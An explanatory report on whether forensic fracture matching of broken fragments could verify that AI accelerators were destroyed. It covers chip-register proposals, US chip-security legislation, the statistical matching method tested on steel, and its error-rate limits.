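# Verifying that AI hardware has been destroyed: matching broken fragments and its limits

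## What a claim of destruction has to prove

Fracture matching is a forensic technique for deciding whether two broken pieces once belonged to the same object. An examiner compares the broken edges of, for example, a knife blade and a snapped-off tip. A positive finding is called a fracture match or physical fit. The technique could in principle help check an owner's claim to have destroyed an AI accelerator (a processor module built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100). As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a scheme for using it this way or a test of it on accelerators. The evidence on its reliability comes from materials such as steel, tape and glass, so applying that evidence to computer chips needs justification.

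### Why governments would count accelerators

Claims of destruction matter to compute governance, the regulation of AI through the hardware it runs on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating hardware rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings that use a lot of power and that outsiders can find, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the number of operations in a training run is a measurable proxy for what the resulting model can do.

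Rules of this kind depend on knowing how many accelerators each owner has. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains why in its proposal for policing large training runs. Each chip would log traces of its activity, and inspectors would examine the logs from a random sample of an owner's chips. The sample is informative only if inspectors draw it from all the owner's chips, because an owner could do forbidden work on unlisted chips that inspectors would never sample.

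The list, or register, has to satisfy an accounting identity for each owner:

chips held = chips made or acquired − chips transferred − chips destroyed

Suppose an owner acquired A chips, transferred T and reported D as destroyed, but F of those D still work. The register shows A − T − D chips when the owner has A − T − D + F, so it undercounts by one for each working chip reported as destroyed.

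The other terms are easier to check than destruction. Few facilities can produce the chips; Shavit counts fewer than two dozen in 2023 that could make chips with fine enough features. A transfer must raise the recipient's holdings by the same number, so a false report of one leaves a mismatch between the two parties' records unless the recipient accepts responsibility for a chip it never received. Destruction has no second party, and it removes the object an inspector would want to examine. This comparison rests only on the arithmetic and is not evidence of how often owners would lie.

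Accelerators would also be retired routinely. They typically stay in use for only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction risk from AI. If a register ran for a decade, most of its early entries would end up marked as destroyed.

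Suppose an owner declares that it has destroyed 10,000 H100 accelerators. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so the batch would have cost about $310 million new. It would have filled a data centre of roughly the smallest size that they think intelligence services could probably locate.

Scher and colleagues' draft requires any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Keeping back 17 chips, or 0.17 per cent of the batch, would be enough to break that rule. If 1 per cent of the batch survived, the owner would have 100 working accelerators that the register listed as destroyed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit above which the draft bans training. At the same speed per chip, 100 would take about four months.

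Diversion means keeping or passing on a working chip that the register lists as destroyed. Other kinds of surveillance might well miss diverted chips. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Someone who diverted 1 per cent of this batch would have a stock close to the size that is hardest to find by looking for data centres.

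### The parts of an accelerator

The processor die, at the centre of an accelerator, is a piece of silicon carrying the circuits that do the calculations. Nvidia's H100 has one, with 80 billion transistors, and its later Blackwell models have two, side by side. Several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor die. Each stack is a pile of thin memory dies that keeps the data in use close enough to the processor to keep it busy.

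The processor die and the memory stacks rest on a thin connecting layer, often made of silicon, whose fine wiring carries data between them. This layer sits on the base board, a small laminated board that spreads the fine contacts out to a coarser grid. A metal lid or stiffening frame protects the assembly from above. Together these parts make up the package, which the manufacturer solders to a larger circuit board that also holds the voltage regulators and connectors. The circuit board goes into a server.

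The computing value sits mostly in the processor die. Scher and colleagues measure chips by operations per second and treat memory as important but secondary. HBM still matters to a verifier because two or three companies dominate its production and a stack could be worth salvaging. The draft treaty would provide for monitoring the production of both HBM and processor dies. The connecting layer, base board, lid and circuit board do no computing useful to a diverter. A working die needs equivalents of these parts, but a well-equipped firm could in principle supply new ones.

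A printed serial number is often on the lid or the circuit board, which are the least valuable parts of an accelerator. A crate of smashed circuit boards with the right serial numbers could therefore come from accelerators whose processor dies are intact and somewhere else. A die can also carry an electronic chip identifier (ECID), a unique number burned into it during manufacture and read electrically.

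### Four conditions

Before an entry is removed from the register, a verifier has to establish four things. They follow from the accounting identity and from the anatomy just described, not from any treaty or technical standard.

- Identity: the object destroyed was the accelerator named in the register. An owner could otherwise practise substitution, presenting another object in place of the registered one. Substituting an equally good working chip would gain the owner nothing in total computing power, since one working chip would still be gone. The profitable substitutes are dead chips, cheaper models and chips already written off.
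- Completeness: all the valuable parts were destroyed. For a Blackwell module that means both processor dies and every memory stack. A verifier who sees one broken die and a bent lid has seen part of an accelerator.
- Irreversibility: nobody can repair the accelerator or harvest working parts from it. A module that will not start may need only a new voltage regulator, and a cracked circuit board can carry a perfectly good package.
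- Count: no debris earns credit twice. One accelerator can break into dozens of pieces, and an owner who sorts them into two bags may try to strike two entries off the register.

A fracture match directly shows only that two pieces were once joined. Its simplest use is to prevent double counting, since two fragments of the same die must together count as one. It can also help establish identity if one fragment is already securely tied to a register entry, because the match extends that tie to the other fragment.

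A match is much weaker evidence of completeness. An examiner can fit together every fragment presented and still not know that a memory stack is missing. Whether a match is good evidence of irreversibility depends on which part broke. Two matching halves of a processor die are good evidence that the die will not work again, but matching the halves of a lid does not show whether the die beneath it is damaged.

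The verifier needs all four conditions to hold for each of the 10,000 accelerators in the batch. Ten thousand correct matches between lid fragments would establish none of the facts about the processor dies that are needed for the register.

### What existing proposals ask for

Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners. Monitoring would begin at the factories, and whoever last held a wafer or die that went missing would be responsible for it. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link the chip's unique ID to that owner. It would need updating whenever someone resold or damaged a chip. Random chip inspections would test whether the directory was still accurate.

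Shavit addresses destruction only in a footnote. If one owner loses many chips or has them destroyed beyond recognition, which Shavit calls a "rare scenario", the authorities could investigate whether the owner is lying to evade oversight. This is sensible for a fire or a shipwreck but poorly suited to ordinary retirement, because a data centre operator that replaces its hardware every few years would trigger an investigation each time. The footnote also does not describe how investigators would tell real destruction from a false report.

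Scher and colleagues go much further, proposing that each country have 120 days to submit a register of its larger clusters. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. The country would then update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from a new international technical body.

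The draft's rule on retirement puts the burden of proof on the owner. Broken, defective and surplus chips still count as working chips until the technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction. Destruction must be overseen and use a method the technical body has approved, and a certificate records the result. The draft also bans the salvage or resale of components without permission. These provisions address much of what completeness and irreversibility require, but they don't include a procedure. The draft leaves the details of destruction to an annex that is still to be written, so it does not settle what an inspector would examine or how much proof a certificate would need.

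The same draft also lets governments cap the yearly production of AI chips at a level that allows for the replacement of ageing ones. If retirements counted towards an owner's allocation of new chips, an owner that falsely claimed to have destroyed an old accelerator would keep it and receive a new one as well.

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 hardware mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. One is a registry that would track each advanced chip from fabrication through deployment to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. Ansari rates such registries "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. That rating applies to the record-keeping. The entry lists destruction as the last stage of a chip's life but gives no method for confirming that it happened.

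Ansari's standard of proof is more useful here. It requires governance hardware to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections aim to do, but not to make it impossible. Applied to the retirement of hardware, the standard would allow a verification scheme to miss some cheating, as long as an owner who cheated on a large enough scale to benefit ran a serious risk of being caught.

### The legal position in late 2026

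The closest thing to a register in American legislation is the Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, soon after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). In early December the bill passed the last committee stage for inclusion in the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

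The House bill is about where chips go, and it deals with retirement only indirectly. An early text on the website of the House Select Committee on China would require export licence holders to report a chip in the wrong place, a chip diverted to another user, or tampering, but not disposal. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip with its current location and user. Such a record would amount to a register, at least for exported chips.

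*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, quotes the bill's March 2026 text. That text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The requirement does not cover accelerators that stay in American data centres. Periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site are one acceptable mechanism. Another draft, on the House Rules Committee's website, also allows periodic certifications that all covered chips "are accounted for". An audit or a certification would expose a missing chip and so put pressure on the owner to explain its absence, but neither sets a standard for proving that the chip no longer exists.

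Electronic location checks, another option under the act, cannot distinguish a destroyed accelerator from one that somebody has unplugged and put in a warehouse, because neither responds. Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia software that reports the identity and location of working processors, has the same limitation. Nvidia announced at the end of November that cloud providers outside the United States must install it, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, which could confirm that a chip is still in place but could not by themselves show why one is missing.

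Under a new rule, the US Commerce Department has restricted remote access to advanced chips since 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* describes the rule as a licence requirement for shipping accelerators to data centres that serve customers in barred countries. The rule controls shipment and use, but older obligations may cover disposal in some cases: an individual export licence can carry its own conditions, exporters have record-keeping duties, and many countries regulate electronic waste. It is an open question whether any of these would require an owner to prove that a particular accelerator is gone, rather than file a document that says so.

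## How two broken surfaces are matched

Forensic examiners match broken objects by eye and under a microscope. A group based mainly at Iowa State University has added a statistical method, tested on steel, that turns the similarity of two broken surfaces into a probability. Both approaches assume that a break leaves details no other break would repeat.

### The examiner's comparison

The *Standard Guide for Forensic Physical Fit Examination* (2024), from the standards organisation ASTM, is a US standard for comparing broken surfaces by eye. It justifies the assumption that each break is unique on the grounds that nobody can reproduce the mixture of applied forces, construction and material properties behind it. ASTM prefers the term "physical fit" because "match" can mislead laypeople.

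An earlier version of the same guide, OSAC's *Standard Guide for Forensic Physical Fit Examination* (2022), describes the procedure. OSAC, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees, drafts forensic standards in the United States. The examiner first examines each piece separately, recording its condition and checking whether wear, distortion or missing material has hidden the features of interest. Keeping the pieces apart prevents material from passing between them and makes the examiner less likely to look at the second piece expecting to find what the first one had.

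The examiner then checks class characteristics, such as colour, shape and pattern, which come from an object's design. A difference in class ends the examination, since a scrap of blue cloth cannot have come from a red shirt. Individual characteristics are accidental features caused by wear or by the break itself, as Nowak explains in *Physical Fit / Fracture Match Analysis*. On two fragments of a processor die, the thickness of the silicon and the layout of the circuits would be class characteristics. An examiner could use them to detect a cheaper model that an owner had substituted for an H100, but not to tell one H100 from another.

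If the class characteristics agree, the examiner puts the edges side by side and compares their overall contours. Scratches, stains or printing that continue across the break also support a fit. Nowak's *Fracture Match Workshop*, a set of training slides from a US Army crime laboratory, mentions that a break may run through a serial number. If the contours don't match and nothing continues across the break, the examiner can stop. If the contours match but are too plain to be distinctive, the examiner uses a microscope to compare finer marks on the edges and on the broken faces.

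The examiner photographs the result and should measure the length of edge that aligns, so that someone else can check the fit. OSAC requires a second qualified examiner to verify any fit used as evidence, and it considers blind verification more robust than verification by someone who knows the first result.

OSAC's guide allows these conclusions:

- Physical fit: the pieces realign in a way that the examiner would not expect to see repeated. This is the strongest association available.
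- No physical fit: the pieces share class characteristics but do not realign, or realign in a way that other pieces could repeat. Unclear cases also belong here, including pieces with burnt areas, missing parts or too few distinctive features.
- Exclusion: the class characteristics differ, so the pieces came from different sources.

There is no separate "inconclusive" verdict. OSAC warns that fragments that do not fit together do not necessarily come from different sources, so an inspector's failure to join two fragments does not show that the owner mixed debris from two accelerators.

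A physical fit requires a broken boundary, because only a break carries evidence about which individual objects were joined. Parts that a manufacturer designed to go together therefore cannot produce one. OSAC gives the examples of a car mirror in its housing and a USB drive in its port, either of which could have been attached to many similar objects. The same reasoning applies to an accelerator module that plugs into a server board.

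OSAC acknowledges that a physical fit is not currently based on a statistical evaluation or on a comparison with every possible source. An examiner can therefore report a fit without estimating how likely a coincidental fit would be. The Iowa State group set out to estimate that probability.

### The scale at which steel surfaces differ

Thompson, Dawood and colleagues published the method in *Nature Communications* as *Quantitative matching of forensic evidence fragments using fracture surface topography* (2024). Their preprint, *Fracture Mechanics-Based Quantitative Matching of Forensic Evidence Fragments* (2021), gives the experimental details. They broke two sets of nine kitchen knives and two sets of ten steel rods, each rod about 6.4 mm wide and 1.6 mm thick. The steel was made of small crystals, or grains, 25 to 35 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) across. They called the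 two sides of each break the base and the tip.

The first task was to find the scale at which one broken surface differs recognisably from another. For this they used the height-height correlation function:

δh(δx) = √⟨[h(x + δx) − h(x)]²⟩

Here h(x) is the height of the surface at position x. To get the typical height difference between points a distance δx apart, we square the height difference for each such pair, average the squares and take the square root.

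On many broken materials, this function follows a power law over some range of distances. Physicists call such surfaces self-affine. Using the two quantities that *Roughness of oxide glass subcritical fracture surfaces* (2017) defines, the law is:

δh(δx) = ℓ(δx/ℓ)<sup>ζ</sup>

The exponent ζ generally lies between 0 and 1. The length ℓ, called the topothesy, is the horizontal distance at which the typical height difference equals that distance. If ζ were 0.5, the typical height difference would double when the horizontal distance quadrupled, so the surface would look rugged close up and flatter from further away.

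Within the self-affine range, those two numbers describe the roughness of the whole surface and of other surfaces of the same material that broke in the same way. A microscope image a few micrometres across shows texture typical of the steel but little that identifies a particular break. Thompson and colleagues found this behaviour at distances below about 10 to 20 µm.

At longer distances, the curve departs from the power law. The departure becomes clear at roughly 100 µm in the preprint, and at 60 to 70 µm for steel rods of the same alloy in *Quantitative matching of forensic evidence fragments utilizing 3D microscopy analysis* (Dawood, Llosa‐Vite and colleagues, 2022). The difference is unsurprising, because the curve bends gradually.

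Both papers connect this scale to the process zone, the small region just ahead of a crack's tip where the stress is high enough to break the material. In this steel, the zone spans two or three grains, about 50 to 75 µm. As the crack advances, its path depends on which grains lie in that zone and how the load reaches them. A second crack in an identical rod passes through a different arrangement of grains, so its hills and valleys at this scale should differ from the first crack's.

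This physical account helps identify which features to compare, but it does not prove that they are unique. The height-height function measures average roughness, so two surfaces could have identical curves without having any hills in common. The preprint states that the uniqueness of the larger features "can be speculated" from the physics, and then tests it.

Dawood and colleagues took height profiles along the same line on a base and its tip and used a filter to separate the long waves from the short ones. The two profiles agreed closely at wavelengths above 100 µm but showed no similarity between 2 and 20 µm, even though they came from the same break. Dawood and colleagues attribute the lack of similarity to small-scale fracture processes common to all the surfaces. They also acknowledge that their mathematics can weaken real correlations at short wavelengths, so the fine detail may contain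 more information than the method can recover.

The distinctive scale also depends on the material. *Scaling exponents for fracture surfaces in homogenous glass and glassy ceramics* reports that the self-affine range in silica glass ends at about 50 to 70 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the limit in steel. *Correlating toughness and roughness in ductile fracture* (2013) finds that the upper limit of this range varies with a material's resistance to crack growth.

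The "two to three grains" rule also doesn't hold for every material. In sandstone, the self-affine range starts at the grain size, about 100 µm, according to *Failure mechanisms and surface roughness statistics of fractured Fontainebleau sandstone* (2007), whereas in the steel it ends below the grain size. An examiner therefore has to measure the curve for each new material, including the silicon in a processor die, which is a single crystal and has no grains.

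### From height maps to a correlation

Thompson and colleagues measured the broken steel with an optical interferometer, an instrument that uses light waves to map height without touching the surface. At 20X magnification, each map covered a square 550 µm on a side, with a height reading about every half micrometre and a height resolution of 20 nanometres. They say a map should span at least ten process zones, or 20 to 30 grains, because a smaller one would contain too few distinctive features to compare reliably.

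The team took nine maps in a row on each surface, with each map overlapping the previous one by 75 per cent. Software then corrected for tilt and removed isolated spikes of noise. The team did not stitch the maps into one large image because, as Dawood and colleagues explain, small errors at the joins would add false features at the wavelengths the team wanted to compare.

The next step is a Fourier transform, which breaks a height map into waves of different lengths and directions and gives the strength, or amplitude, of each. Thompson and colleagues compare these amplitudes and ignore where the crests fall, which makes the comparison more tolerant of small errors in lining up the two maps. The amplitudes can also be compared directly even though a hill on the base faces a hollow on the tip, because turning a wave upside down doesn't change its amplitude.

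They calculate the correlation r between the two sets of amplitudes in separate frequency bands. A value near 1 means that the waves that are strong on one surface are also strong on the other, and the weak ones are weak on both. For this steel, the useful bands are 5–10 and 10–20 waves per millimetre (wavelengths of 200–100 µm and 100–50 µm). At higher frequencies, the values for matching and non-matching surfaces increasingly overlap, as the earlier analysis of roughness would suggest.

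In one set of nine broken knives, comparing every base with every tip gives 9 true pairs and 72 false ones. With nine maps per surface, that makes 81 matching and 648 non-matching image comparisons. Most of the matching comparisons were clearly distinct from the non-matching ones, but three were ambiguous and one was indistinguishable from a non-match. A lost grain or an unusually steep feature can make a single map unreliable. Combining all nine maps from each surface completely separated the true pairs from the false ones in this set.

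Each comparison of a base with a tip therefore produces a table of 18 correlations, with a row for each frequency band and a column for each map. Before modelling the table, Thompson and colleagues apply the Fisher z transformation to every entry:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

Correlations cannot exceed 1, so high values vary less than moderate ones. The transformation stretches the scale near 1 to even out this variation. Going from r = 0.50 to 0.55 raises z by 0.07, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by 0.36.

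### From correlations to odds

The team then fits two probability models to surfaces whose origin it knows. One model, f<sub>1</sub>, describes the tables that matching surfaces produce. The other, f<sub>2</sub>, describes the tables from non-matching surfaces. Both use a matrix-variate t distribution, a bell-shaped distribution for whole tables of numbers with fatter tails than the normal distribution. Apart from factors that do not depend on the observed table X, its density is:

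|I + Σ<sup>−1</sup>(X − M)Ω<sup>−1</sup>(X − M)<sup>T</sup>|<sup>−(ν + 10)/2</sup>

The vertical bars denote a determinant and I is the identity matrix. M is the average table for that class, Σ describes how the two frequency bands vary together, and Ω describes how the nine maps vary together. The density falls as X moves away from M.

Ω matters because neighbouring maps show much of the same surface, so treating the nine maps as independent evidence would exaggerate the strength of a match. In the model, adjacent maps have a correlation of ρ, maps two places apart have a correlation of ρ², and so on.

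The degrees of freedom, ν, control how quickly the tails thin out and so how improbable an unusual table is under the model. The training sets were too small to estimate ν, so Thompson and colleagues tried values from 3 to 30 and recommend 10 to 15. The numerical strength of a reported match therefore depends partly on a setting the researchers chose by experiment.

For a new pair of fragments, the examiner measures X and evaluates both models. The likelihood ratio, f<sub>1</sub>(X)/f<sub>2</sub>(X), gives how much more probable the observed similarity is if the pieces were joined than if they were not. If p is the probability of a match before anyone looks at the surfaces, the probability P afterwards follows from Bayes' theorem:

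P = p f<sub>1</sub>(X) / [p f<sub>1</sub>(X) + (1 − p) f<sub>2</sub>(X)]

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

P/(1 − P) = [p/(1 − p)] × [f<sub>1</sub>(X)/f<sub>2</sub>(X)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Both research papers set the prior probability p at 0.5, which makes the prior odds 1 to 1, and declare a match when the posterior probability P is above 0.5.

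An inspector sorting debris would usually start from much lower odds. In the study by Dawood and colleagues, every true match had a posterior probability above 0.9996 with equal priors, which implies a likelihood ratio of at least about 0.9996/0.0004, or 2,500. Suppose an inspector holds one fragment and has a tray of 1,000 others, exactly one of which was joined to it. The inspector picks a fragment from the tray at random and obtains a likelihood ratio of 2,500. The prior odds were 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 2,500/999, or about 2.5 to 1. The probability of a match is therefore about 71 per cent, whereas the same likelihood ratio with equal priors gives about 99.96 per cent.

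The likelihood ratio also depends on which non-matching surfaces were used to estimate f<sub>2</sub>. In these experiments they were other breaks in the same kind of steel, which is the right comparison for a broken knife when many identical knives exist. For accelerators, the equivalent would be other dies of the same model, broken by the same machine. A model trained on steel could not give a meaningful ratio for dies.

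An examiner also has to find the right places to compare. Dawood and colleagues held each base and tip parallel in a fixture and started imaging 1 mm from a known edge, so they knew which map on one surface corresponded to which map on the other. An examiner with a bin of fragments would not know this. Computer-vision methods for reassembling broken objects might help with the initial search. *Gmd* (2026), for example, describes the hollows and bulges around selected points on 3D scans of broken faces and compares the descriptions to propose pairs. An examiner could then apply the statistical test to these pairs, with a prior that reflects how many candidates the search covered.

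### How much broken surface the method needs

The number of maps and their overlap determine the length of surface that a fragment must retain. If each map has width F, there are k maps, and each overlaps the last by a fraction o, they span:

L = F[1 + (k − 1)(1 − o)]

The method needs about 1.65 mm of continuous broken surface. Nine square maps, each 550 µm wide, with 75 per cent overlap span 550 × (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 1,650 µm. Five maps with 50 per cent overlap span the same distance, 550 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1,650 µm. The surface must also be at least 0.55 mm across to fill the maps, which could limit the method's use on thin objects.

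When Thompson and colleagues covered the same 1.65 mm with three maps placed side by side, every version of the model produced at least one false match. With five half-overlapping maps and ν set to 10, there were none. Overlapping maps capture most of the strip twice, and a troublesome feature falls in a different part of each map.

A shorter strip might work. When Thompson and colleagues trained the model on all nine maps, five consecutive maps from each test surface were enough for correct classification at the recommended setting of 10. Five maps at 75 per cent overlap span 1.1 mm. But the test surfaces included those used for training, so 1.65 mm is the safer figure to plan around. Dawood and colleagues later needed a longer strip of 2.24 mm, covered by six 640 µm maps at 50 per cent overlap.

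These lengths apply to steel with grains of about 30 µm. If other materials also need ten process zones per map, the necessary strip will grow or shrink in proportion to the distinctive scale. Dawood and colleagues report that, in preliminary work on ceramics and plastic car parts, they could distinguish matching from non-matching surfaces about as well after adjusting the imaging scale, but they say each class of material needs further study.

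Visual comparison has no agreed minimum edge length. OSAC knows of no published study of the shortest glass edge an examiner can use, but notes that examiners have succeeded in proficiency tests with fragments of about 5 mm.

Crushing an accelerator into finer pieces makes repair less plausible but leaves fewer faces long enough to match.

### What degrades a comparison

Grains can fall out of one face during the break, leaving a pit with no counterpart on the other. Dawood and colleagues found that matching with six half-overlapping maps still worked with about 10 per cent of the area missing. They expect to need more maps if grain loss or heavy corrosion has removed more than that. Adding maps requires a longer surviving surface, which a small fragment may not have.

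The method suits brittle or semi-brittle fractures whose surfaces stay fairly flat over several hundred micrometres. A ductile material such as soft metal stretches before it separates, so the two edges may no longer have the same shape. If the crack winds and its height varies by about a millimetre, the microscope must cover a much greater depth while still resolving detail below a micrometre, and steep features can hide what lies beside them. Dawood and colleagues say such surfaces would need additional mathematical treatment.

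Fragments can be damaged further after the break. OSAC lists wear, environmental exposure and poor collection or handling among the limits on any physical fit examination, and warns that mishandling at the scene or in transport could severely restrict work on glass. Examiners should therefore protect the broken edges, record any cleaning and pack each item to prevent further damage. They should also limit contact between the edges while aligning them, because pressing two fragments together can damage the features used to match them.

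Industrial scrap usually travels loose in a bin, where the broken faces would grind against one another. Neither OSAC nor the two steel studies measured how much grinding the faces can undergo and still be matched. An owner with something to hide could exploit this uncertainty by packing debris carelessly, because the expected verdict is "no physical fit" both for badly worn fragments of one die and for fragments of two different dies.

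One precaution would be to record the surfaces before anyone moves the debris. Dawood and colleagues tested silicone casts, which crime laboratories already use to record tool marks. A cast takes about 15 minutes to harden and reproduced features with wavelengths down to about 20 µm, finer than the comparison requires. The main difficulty was trapped air, which formed bubbles 70 to 200 µm across, similar in size to the features being compared. A cast with bubbles in view was unusable. Thinning the silicone with acetone and lowering it onto the surface at an angle solved the problem.

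The good casts matched the original steel with the same high probabilities as the steel pieces matched each other. This makes casts useful as records, but it also means somebody can copy a broken surface at the scales the method compares, even if nobody can repeat the break. An inspector who receives only a cast or a height map has evidence of a surface's shape, but would still need to examine the fragment to know that it is silicon from a broken die.

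## Error rates, from one pair to a whole batch

An examiner or program comparing two fragments can make two kinds of error. A false match is a finding that the fragments were once joined when they were not, and a false non-match is a finding that they were not joined when they were. When accelerators are retired, a false match could give an owner credit for a destruction that never happened, and a false non-match would throw suspicion on an honest owner. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these errors. In a test with 90 non-matching pairs and 10 matching ones, a program that always answered "no match" would be 90 per cent accurate despite missing every match.

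### Software on broken steel

Thompson and colleagues tested their software on all 38 of their knives and rods. They trained the model on each of the four sets in turn and tested it on the other three. With nine maps per surface and a cut-off probability of 0.5, the software classified every pair correctly at the lower settings of ν, the number that controls how quickly the model's tails thin out. At higher settings, it made one false match. That match had a probability very close to 0.5 and every true pair had a probability close to 1, so a somewhat higher cut-off would have removed the error.

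When the team gave these models fewer consecutive maps, low values of ν produced false matches and high values produced false non-matches. Even with five or more maps, ν values of 20 and 30 each produced one false non-match.

Models trained on five half-overlapping maps made no errors if they used at least four of those maps and ν was below 20. Three side-by-side maps produced false matches at every setting when the model was tested on a different set of specimens. The same three maps had given perfect results in an easier test, in which the team left out one surface at a time and trained the model on the rest of the same set. A verifier who checked the software within a single batch of broken chips could therefore easily overrate it.

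A cut-off of 0.5 gives false matches and missed matches equal weight. An inspector who worried more about false matches would raise it. Thompson and colleagues set a tolerable false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 and used the scores of the non-matching pairs to estimate the cut-off needed to achieve it, taking the cautious end of a 95 per cent confidence range. With ν at 10, the highest cut-off from any training set was 0.8814, and the software still classified every pair correctly. They suggest treating probabilities between 0.5 and 0.88 as inconclusive.

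The rate of 1 in 10,000 is a modelled figure. The experiments contained only a few hundred non-matching pairs of specimens, too few to measure an error that rare, so the estimate depends on how the scores behave beyond the range of the data. Thompson and colleagues also could not thoroughly check the model's probabilities, because nearly all were below 0.001 or above 0.999, which left too few in between to compare with actual outcomes.

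The team also broke nine more knives by twisting them, which left a curved crack and a swirling texture unlike anything in the training sets. They used the models they had already trained, with five overlapping maps and ν set to 10. Every true pair had a match probability above 99.999 per cent, and no non-matching pair exceeded 0.05 per cent.

Two smaller tests by the same group also produced no errors. Dawood and colleagues broke ten steel rods and made a silicone cast of one face from each break. They compared bases with tips, bases with casts, and tips with casts, for a total of 30 true pairs and 270 non-matching ones. No non-matching pair had a match probability above 0.005. The paper's main text says the model was trained on a separate set of rods, but a caption says it was trained on other images of the same surfaces, which would have made the test easier.

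*Physics and Statistical Models for Physical Match Analysis Utilizing 3D Microscopy* (Bastawros, 2023), the group's final report to the US Justice Department, describes a test on a hacksaw blade broken in 11 places. The 22 broken faces can form 231 pairs, of which 11 are true matches. The software classified all 231 correctly, whether it was trained on the blade itself or on steel rods of a different composition. The lowest match probability for a true pair was 0.99998, and the highest for a non-matching pair was 0.019.

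### What zero errors can prove

A method that makes no errors in a small test may still make them fairly often. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For large n this is close to 3/n. The table applies the formula to the true pairs in each steel test, counting each break once.

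| Test | True pairs | Errors | Upper bound on false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of knives and rods | 38 | 0 | 7.6% |
| Twisted knives | 9 | 0 | 28% |
| Both of the above | 47 | 0 | 6.2% |
| Ten rods, base against tip | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Hacksaw blade | 11 | 0 | 24% |

With only 47 true pairs, Thompson and colleagues therefore cannot rule out a false non-match rate of about 6 per cent. This figure slightly favours the method, because the formula assumes that the settings were fixed before the test, but the researchers chose the recommended number of maps and value of ν partly by seeing which combinations avoided errors. The twisted knives are a cleaner test, but there were only nine.

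The bound on false matches looks much tighter. Comparing every base with every wrong tip in the same set gives 72 non-matching pairs in each of the three knife sets and 90 in each of the two rod sets, or 396 in all. If those were independent trials, finding no errors would imply a false-match rate below about 0.8 per cent.

The 396 pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 47 specimens. Each base appears in eight or nine pairs, so a single base with an unusually plain surface could cause several false matches, and a set of specimens that happened to contain no such base would make the method look better than it is. A very cautious analyst could use each specimen only once, which would leave 22 non-matching pairs and an upper bound of about 13 per cent on the false-match rate. The upper bound that the evidence supports lies somewhere between 0.8 and 13 per cent, and finding it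 would take a model of how much the pairs have in common.

Confirming a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 by direct observation would take about 30,000 independent non-matching comparisons without an error. If each specimen appeared only once, that would mean breaking 60,000 objects. These bounds also account only for chance variation in sampling similar specimens, so they do not describe the error rate on an untested material.

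### Human examiners

Claytor and Davis, two forensic scientists, first ran the hacksaw test on human examiners in 2010, sending broken blades and silicone casts to several laboratories. According to Bastawros, 157 of the 173 answers were correct, or 91 per cent. He does not say how many of the other 16 were false matches, false non-matches or inconclusive. This matters to a verifier because 16 false matches would make the examination nearly useless against cheating, while 16 inconclusive answers would mean extra work.

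The software's perfect score on one of these blades does not show that it recognises true pairs more reliably than people do, because an examiner who recognised 91 per cent of true pairs would get all 11 right about a third of the time. Its result on the 220 non-matching pairs is more impressive, though those pairs come from just 22 faces.

In *Assessing the Strength of Trace Evidence Fracture Fits*, Trejos, Romero and colleagues (2024) divided the torn edge of duct tape into small sections, or bins, and had examiners score each bin as a fit, a non-fit or inconclusive. The edge similarity score is the percentage of the edge scored as a fit, with inconclusive bins counting half. The bin scores also show a reviewer where the examiner saw agreement, which a verdict alone does not.

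The team tried the method in two exercises with 38 participants from 23 laboratories. Each participant examined seven pairs, making 266 examinations in total. Overall accuracy ranged from 90 to 100 per cent. In the first exercise, participants had written instructions and an optional training session. Accuracy improved in the second, when every participant had to attend a one-to-one online training session. Participants in the second exercise disagreed most about the score for a true fit that the organisers had chosen because it was difficult. Stretching had distorted part of its edge, and participants marked many of the bins there as inconclusive.

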